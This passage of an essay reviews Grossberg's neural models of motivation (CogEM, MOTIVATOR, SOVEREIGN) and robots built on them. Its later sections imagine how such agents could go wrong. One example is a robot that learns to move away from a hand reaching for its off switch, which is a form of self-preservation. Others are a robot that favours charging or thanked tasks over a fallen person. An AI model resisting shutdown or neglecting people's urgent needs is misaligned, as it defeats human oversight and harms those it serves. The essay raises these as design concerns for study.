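$$\text{error} = \text{reward just now} + \text{value now} - \text{previous value}$$

This formula has no term for hunger. If a hungry rat has learned that a light signaling food is worth 8, the stored value is still 8 after a big meal. It falls only when the rat tries the food again and finds it less rewarding than expected.

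Peter Dayan proposed a remedy in 2001. As Dranias and colleagues describe it, he added a "hard-wired evaluator" that weights rewards by hunger and satiety, and a learned path by which a cue can activate it. They object that he didn't say where in the brain the evaluator is, that his model merges the amygdala with the orbitofrontal cortex, and that revaluation changes the vigour of a response but not the attention a cue gets. These are fair objections to a brain model, but for someone building an agent, Dayan's solution looks very similar to MOTIVATOR's. In both, the cue calls up an expected outcome, and current hunger determines its weight.

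Dranias and colleagues' other objection concerns timing. Suppose a light comes on, there is a wait, and then a reward of 1 arrives. All values start at 0, and for simplicity each error fully corrects the value of the preceding step. On trial 1, the error comes at the reward, and the wait's value becomes 1. On trial 2, the error comes at the start of the wait, and the light's value becomes 1. On trial 3, the error comes at the light. If dopamine signals this error, the burst should move gradually back from the reward to the cue as the animal learns. Dranias and colleagues reply that real bursts occur only at the cue and the reward, and that the burst at the cue grows while the one at the reward shrinks, as happens in their own model.

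This objection is much weaker since Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the dopamine response in mice does shift gradually from reward to cue. It was never decisive, because only some versions of TD learning predict a gradual shift. If each error updates the values of the light and the wait together, they rise in step, so no error appears between them and the burst moves from the reward to the light without passing through the time between. TD learning can therefore accommodate either result, but a gradual shift is hard for MOTIVATOR to explain.

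A designer could also make hunger part of the situation that the learner recognises, so that "light while hungry" and "light while full" get separate values. This works after enough experience of both, but a learner that has only seen the light while hungry has no value for the other case. It can avoid that problem by using TD errors to learn which tastes follow the light, then multiplying those tastes by the current drives. It would then compute the same sum as MOTIVATOR, though in a different learning system. Both can revalue the light instantly because they store the contents of an outcome separately from the need for them.

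Dranias and colleagues criticise a model by Frank and Claus because it revalued a cue only after an extra session pairing the cue with the food the animal was sated on. Animals revalue a simple cue without such a session, though they need one for higher-order cues.

PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value), a rival account of dopamine by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, has one system that governs how dopamine cells respond to rewards and another that governs how they respond to cues. MOTIVATOR also has partly separate paths for the two, so the models are closer to each other than either is to simple TD learning. But PVLV's division is about when dopamine cells fire, and it doesn't by itself explain how a cue's value changes after a meal.

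### Where hunger changes value

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls agrees that the hypothalamus brings together signals of hunger and satiety. But he thinks these signals adjust the reward value of food in the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas in MOTIVATOR the amygdala and hypothalamus calculate the value before it reaches the orbitofrontal cortex.

Critchley and Rolls (1996) found that hunger affects how orbitofrontal cells in primates respond to the sight and smell of food, as both theories predict. But in some cells that responded to a food through more than one sense, the effect specific to the food eaten did not appear in every sense. This is weak evidence against MOTIVATOR, in which a single amygdala value should affect all the cues for a food.

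The lesion evidence supports MOTIVATOR on this point. Animals without an amygdala don't turn away from the cue for a food they have eaten their fill of, as they should if hunger signals could adjust value in the orbitofrontal cortex without the amygdala. The amygdala is therefore necessary for the shift, but it could be needed to link the cue to the right food rather than to calculate the new value.

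MOTIVATOR has more difficulty explaining how a cue can make a sated animal eat. Petrovich and Gallagher (2007), in *Control of food consumption by learned cues*, review experiments in which cues that rats had learned to associate with food later made them eat when sated. They attribute the effect to a network of the amygdala, the lateral hypothalamus and the medial prefrontal cortex. In MOTIVATOR, a lower drive always makes a cue less valuable. The model might still produce some extra eating, because the simulated drives never fall to zero and the cue adds to the amygdala's response to the food, but Dranias and colleagues did not simulate this case. In Petrovich and Gallagher's account, the amygdala and lateral hypothalamus, which MOTIVATOR uses to match value to need, also help cues trigger eating without need. The model doesn't specify when each should happen.

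## Agents built on these circuits and whether their goals stay appropriate

MOTIVATOR's simulated choices end with an eye movement towards a picture. A hungry animal usually has to walk to its food, and remembering the route helps. Gnadt and Grossberg added the abilities to travel to a goal and remember the route in SOVEREIGN, a simulated animal they described in 2008.

### A route through a virtual maze

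SOVEREIGN's simulated animal moves through a three-dimensional virtual maze shaped like a plus sign. The corridors end at a triangle, a star, a cross and a square. At first the animal only reacts to what it sees. It heads for the triangle, visual motion makes its head turn, and the star comes into view. Its path wanders, but after learning, it takes an efficient route to the reward.

While the agent explores, one working memory stores the order of the objects it has seen, and another stores the turns it has made and the distances between them. Each stored sequence trains a population of cells to respond to the whole sequence, and this population serves as a plan. Populations for longer sequences can suppress those for shorter ones, so the agent can select a new route even if it consists of familiar pieces. Grossberg compares this to learning the word "myself" when you already know "my", "self"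 and "elf".

CogEM's drives then select among the plans. In SOVEREIGN, several gated dipoles compete, and the one with the best current combination of need and cues wins. The winning dipole strengthens the plans that have previously led to the reward that matches that need.

This is a real extension of CogEM, since the thing that gains value is now a sequence of actions. But Grossberg calls the maze perhaps the simplest environment that needs all of SOVEREIGN's parts, and programmers wrote several of those parts by hand. His 2019 article sets out how a successor, SOVEREIGN2, would replace them:

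| Ability | SOVEREIGN | Plan for SOVEREIGN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise one view of an object | Learned | Learned from noisier, more realistic images |
| Group the views of one object | Programmed | Learned while the eyes scan the object |
| Turn towards movement | Programmed | A neural model of eye movements |
| Keep track of its own position | Programmed | Learned by model cells that respond to places |
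| Learn a route as a sequence | Learned | Learned, with feedback to stabilise the memory |
| Reach for the goal | Absent | Learned through random arm movements |

SOVEREIGN2 is a research plan. Grossberg says that combining its components in one system "will require a sustained research program", and his 2025 article doesn't report that anyone has built it. He and his colleagues had already simulated many of the components separately. One component, a model of reaching, can touch a target with the end of a tool on its first try, without measuring the tool. Nobody has shown that the components still work when they all run together and learn at the same time, which seems to me the hard part of building an agent.

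The maze also provides little evidence about how the agent handles competing needs, because the 2019 article describes no trial in which hunger favoured one corridor and another drive favoured a different one.

### Robots that learned from collisions

Chang and Gaudiano (1998), in *Application of biological learning theories to mobile robot avoidance and approach behaviors*, tested a smaller version of the circuit, Grossberg's 1971 conditioning model, by using it to control a pair of physical wheeled robots. The Khepera is about two inches across and has infrared sensors, while the Pioneer 1 is about 18 inches long and uses sonar.

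In these robots, the sensor readings are the conditioned stimuli and a collision is the unconditioned stimulus. A collision fires a fear node, and the active sensor cells learn to fire that node themselves and to inhibit the turn the robot was making. Eleven cells represent the possible turns, from hard left to hard right. If the robot hits a box while turning right, similar sensor readings will later suppress right turns, and the robot will choose the turn that still has the most support.

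To train the Khepera, the experimenters switched on one turning cell until the robot hit something, then switched on another, and repeated this. At intervals they paused learning and counted collisions over 500 steps. Before training, the count was close to 500 because the robot hit an obstacle and stayed there. After 50 training collisions, the count was almost zero, and the Pioneer needed about 60. The network had no information about either robot's shape or sensor positions. The only change between robots was to reverse the sonar readings, which get smaller as objects get closer.

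Chang and Gaudiano also trained the Khepera to approach light, which stood in for food. They rewarded it whenever the light it detected increased enough, and it learned to follow a flashlight. They then gave one network both a fear drive and a "pleasure" drive that depended on hunger. Two linked gated dipoles turned hunger off after the robot "ate" and on again later. A large meal kept hunger off for about 250 time units and a small one for about 150. The robot approached the light only when the hunger signal was on, and avoided obstacles on the way.

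A real robot has used the circuit to match its behaviour to a changing need, but the evidence is much stronger for avoidance than for hunger. The experimenters give a learning curve from five training runs for avoidance. When they tested the two drives together, they said only that learning "developed quite nicely" and gave no count of correct and incorrect approaches.

The robots' learning was also limited to which sensors went with which turns. The designers had already decided that collisions were bad and light was good, and wrote a different learning rule for each. One rule inhibits the turn that came before a collision, and the other encourages turns towards light.

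A robot that only reacts can also get stuck behind an obstacle between it and its target. Chang and Gaudiano proposed adding plans, with "frustration" when a plan fails, but did not build that version. SOVEREIGN and the gated dipole offer similar mechanisms.

Baloch and Waxman had already used a variant of the circuit in 1991 in MAVIN, a mobile robot, as one part of a larger system for visual learning and navigation. Chang and Gaudiano call the MAVIN results very impressive but give no figures. They also describe a robot by Bühlmeier and Manteuffel that used the basic network to predict collisions and had prewired avoidance movements.

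These experiments show that the circuit can control a robot, but they didn't compare it with alternatives. Chang and Gaudiano note that their method for combining turns would be easy to replace with a comparable one.

### What agents without the circuit show

*An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006) describes another way to give a robot competing needs, which does not depend on Grossberg's account of the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex. The system treats a robot's goals as a set of drives, keeps their levels comparable, and lets their priorities change over the robot's lifetime. The drives produce reward signals that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can use.

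Language models, which have no designed drives, pose the more serious challenge. In his 2025 article, Grossberg says that they have "no values, intelligence, or goals" because of how they heap together information from the internet. As an example of their weakness, he cites Petrov and colleagues, who gave several models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The models scored less than 5% on average.

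That example is badly out of date. In July 2025, the month his article appeared, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In any case, the scores were never good evidence about values, since people can have excellent or terrible values whatever their mathematical ability.

Robots are better evidence because Grossberg's blueprint is for controlling a body. In SayCan, a system Google researchers presented in 2022, a language model rated how much each of a robot's skills would help with a request, and a second learned score estimated whether each skill would work where the robot was. When someone said they had spilled a drink, the robot could find a sponge and bring it to them. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robot arms directly and can fold origami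 or pack a snack into a bag.

I think these results refute the strongest version of Grossberg's claim, that an agent needs a CogEM circuit to recognise objects and act on them in pursuit of a goal. Both systems come from the deep learning tradition that he rejects.

A robot that is told to pack a snack doesn't have to decide whether packing is worth doing, because people chose the task. Its success therefore doesn't refute the weaker claim that an autonomous agent needs some way to weigh what it recognises against what it currently needs. Testing that claim would require a robot that runs for months, looks after its own battery and joints, and gets several requests at once.

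Even there, the valuation needn't look like CogEM. A designer could put the battery level in a language model's input, along with the requests and some instructions about priorities. If the model then reliably charged when it should, it would perform the function of a value category without having one. Grossberg's remark about the internet also leaves out later training, in which developers reward some responses and penalise others. This gives a model stable tendencies to choose some outcomes over others. These tendencies affect what an agent does, though whether to call them "values" is partly a question about words.

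Grossberg also objects that deep learning is unreliable because new learning can suddenly wipe out old memories, which he calls intolerable where failures have serious consequences. A robot that keeps learning on the job might lose priorities as well as facts this way. The two robot results above measure success at tasks, so they don't answer this objection. A memory that resists change will also preserve a bad priority, so stability is an advantage only if the robot learned the right priorities in the first place.

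### Appropriate for the robot, or for people

Grossberg writes that CogEM triggers "context-appropriate actions", meaning actions that suit the agent's own needs and situation. People who worry about what a robot will do, however, are usually concerned with whether its actions suit them.

Imagine a household robot with two drives, one to charge its battery and one to help. As in MOTIVATOR, the value of each option is the strength of the drive times the learned strength of the cue. These numbers are made up:

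| Situation | Go to the charger | Answer the request |
|---|---|---|
| Battery nearly full | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Battery nearly empty | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

The robot helps when its battery is full and charges when it is empty, which is sensible because a robot with a dead battery can't help anyone. A person who wants a cushion can wait while the robot charges.

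Suppose the person has fallen and is asking for a phone. If the robot hasn't learned to tell this request from the other one, the numbers stay the same and it goes to the charger. It leaves a fallen person without a phone even though its circuit is working properly.

The designer could raise the helping drive from 0.5 to 1.1, so that the request scores 0.88 and wins. But then the robot will also drain its battery to fetch cushions. It would be better to teach the robot that some requests matter more than others, or to add a separate drive for emergencies. CogEM allows either, but it doesn't specify which drives to include or how strong to make them.

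A teacher can also get this wrong. Suppose the robot's reward is being thanked. Conditioned reinforcer learning then gives value to whatever predicts thanks. People tend to thank a robot for bringing a cushion, but an injured person may not say anything. The robot could therefore learn to rank bringing cushions above responding to emergencies, even if its learning rule works correctly.

I infer that survival drives need particular care. In Chang and Gaudiano's network, the survival signal is always on, and the robot learns to avoid whatever leads up to its fear node firing. If designers let a sudden drop in power fire that node, a robot might learn to move away from a hand reaching for its off switch. Nobody has reported this in such a robot, but it would be ordinary avoidance learning and wouldn't require any concept of being switched off.

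One way to guard against such things is to give some behaviours fixed priority. Chang and Gaudiano mention a robot by Pfeifer and Verschure in which avoiding obstacles directly inhibits approaching targets, and they consider it an advantage that their own network has no such built-in preference. They may be right about learning in an unknown environment, but if a robot works near people, I'd want avoiding collisions with them to take priority every time, however strong the robot's hunger drive is.

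Grossberg writes that SOVEREIGN2 could learn from the world alone, but that a human could also supervise it at any time. Rewards and punishments would guide its learning. He imagines a "classroom" of robots that learn skills by watching a teacher from different positions. In his 2025 article, he describes how a baby comes to value its mother's face because she feeds and comforts it. This value draws the baby's attention to her, which helps it learn to look where she is looking and to connect her words with what it sees.

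A robot that valued its teacher in this way would probably be easier to teach. But it would value the teacher as a source of rewards, which isn't the same as valuing what is good for the teacher. Grossberg doesn't discuss in either article how to choose drives or teachers so that a robot's goals fit what people want. His models describe how an agent pursues the values it has, but the second sense of "appropriate" depends mostly on where those values come from.

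### Reading a value from a cell

Grossberg argues that his models are explainable because particular cells have known functions, which is useful to a person supervising such a robot. If the household robot ignores a request, an engineer can look at the two value categories and see that it did so because charging had a value of 0.81 and helping had a value of 0.40.

For recognition, Grossberg points to fuzzy ARTMAP, a learning system from the same family of models. At any stage of training, its weights translate into if-then rules that explain its predictions. He contrasts this with deep learning, which he calls untrustworthy because it is not explainable.

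The Khepera robot's avoidance circuit is small enough that you could check it for mistakes before deploying the robot. The circuit has 66 weights connecting six sensors to 11 turning cells, and Chang and Gaudiano plot them in a single graph. The graph shows that the sensors on the right inhibit right turns.

Judging whether an agent's goals are still appropriate gets harder as the agent learns more. In MOTIVATOR, the amygdala's value categories learn to respond to combinations of tastes and drives, so what they represent depends on training. A large SOVEREIGN2 would also have many learned plans feeding into these categories. The names given to nodes can mislead too. The Khepera robot's "pleasure" node responds to hunger and to cues for light, and its name adds nothing to that function.

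An agent's values can be readable without being good. An engineer who finds that the agent assigned 0.81 to charging knows why it didn't bring the phone to the person who had fallen, but still has to decide what the number should have been. I'd still much rather have the number, because it lets someone find the problem before the next fall.

### When the same circuits choose badly

A robot with the right drives could still make poor choices. Grossberg and William Gutowski argued that the circuits themselves lead people to make such choices. Their Affective Balance Theory uses CogEM's interactions between cognition and emotion to explain the irrational choices under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied.

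Kahneman and Tversky's account, prospect theory, fits such choices with algebraic rules. Grossberg says that his theory simulates their data and, unlike prospect theory, also explains preference reversals. In a typical reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. He credits CogEM with having "predicted" the data, in the sense that its circuits came first. That's generous, since he and Gutowski worked out the explanation after seeing the data, but it is still impressive if circuits designed for conditioning also fit gambling choices.

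According to Grossberg, evolution left us with such circuits because they work most of the time, but they can break down when the options are risky and probabilistic.

The gated dipole from CogEM illustrates how a good mechanism can distort a choice. The settings here are the same as in the fear and relief example, but the ON channel represents a favourable response to an offer and the OFF channel an unfavourable one. If an offer with an input of 1 arrives when the dipole is at rest, the favourable response exceeds the unfavourable one by 0.5, just as fear exceeded relief by 0.5 when the shock began.

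Now suppose the dipole first settles to an offer of 3, so that the ON store falls to 1/5. If the offer then drops to 1, the ON signal is only $2 \times 1/5 = 0.4$, while OFF is still 0.5. The response to the same offer is now unfavourable by 0.1. This is my own illustration of a context effect, and the full theory has more to it.

This could lead a robot to turn down a useful job because a better one had just been cancelled, and the order of people's requests would affect who got help. A designer could remove the effect by replacing the transmitter stores with fixed weights. But those stores also produce the burst of frustration that helps an agent give up on food that no longer comes, so the designer would need another way to do that. A less drastic fix would be to let the stores refill before the robot compares the next two requests, if the requests can wait that long.
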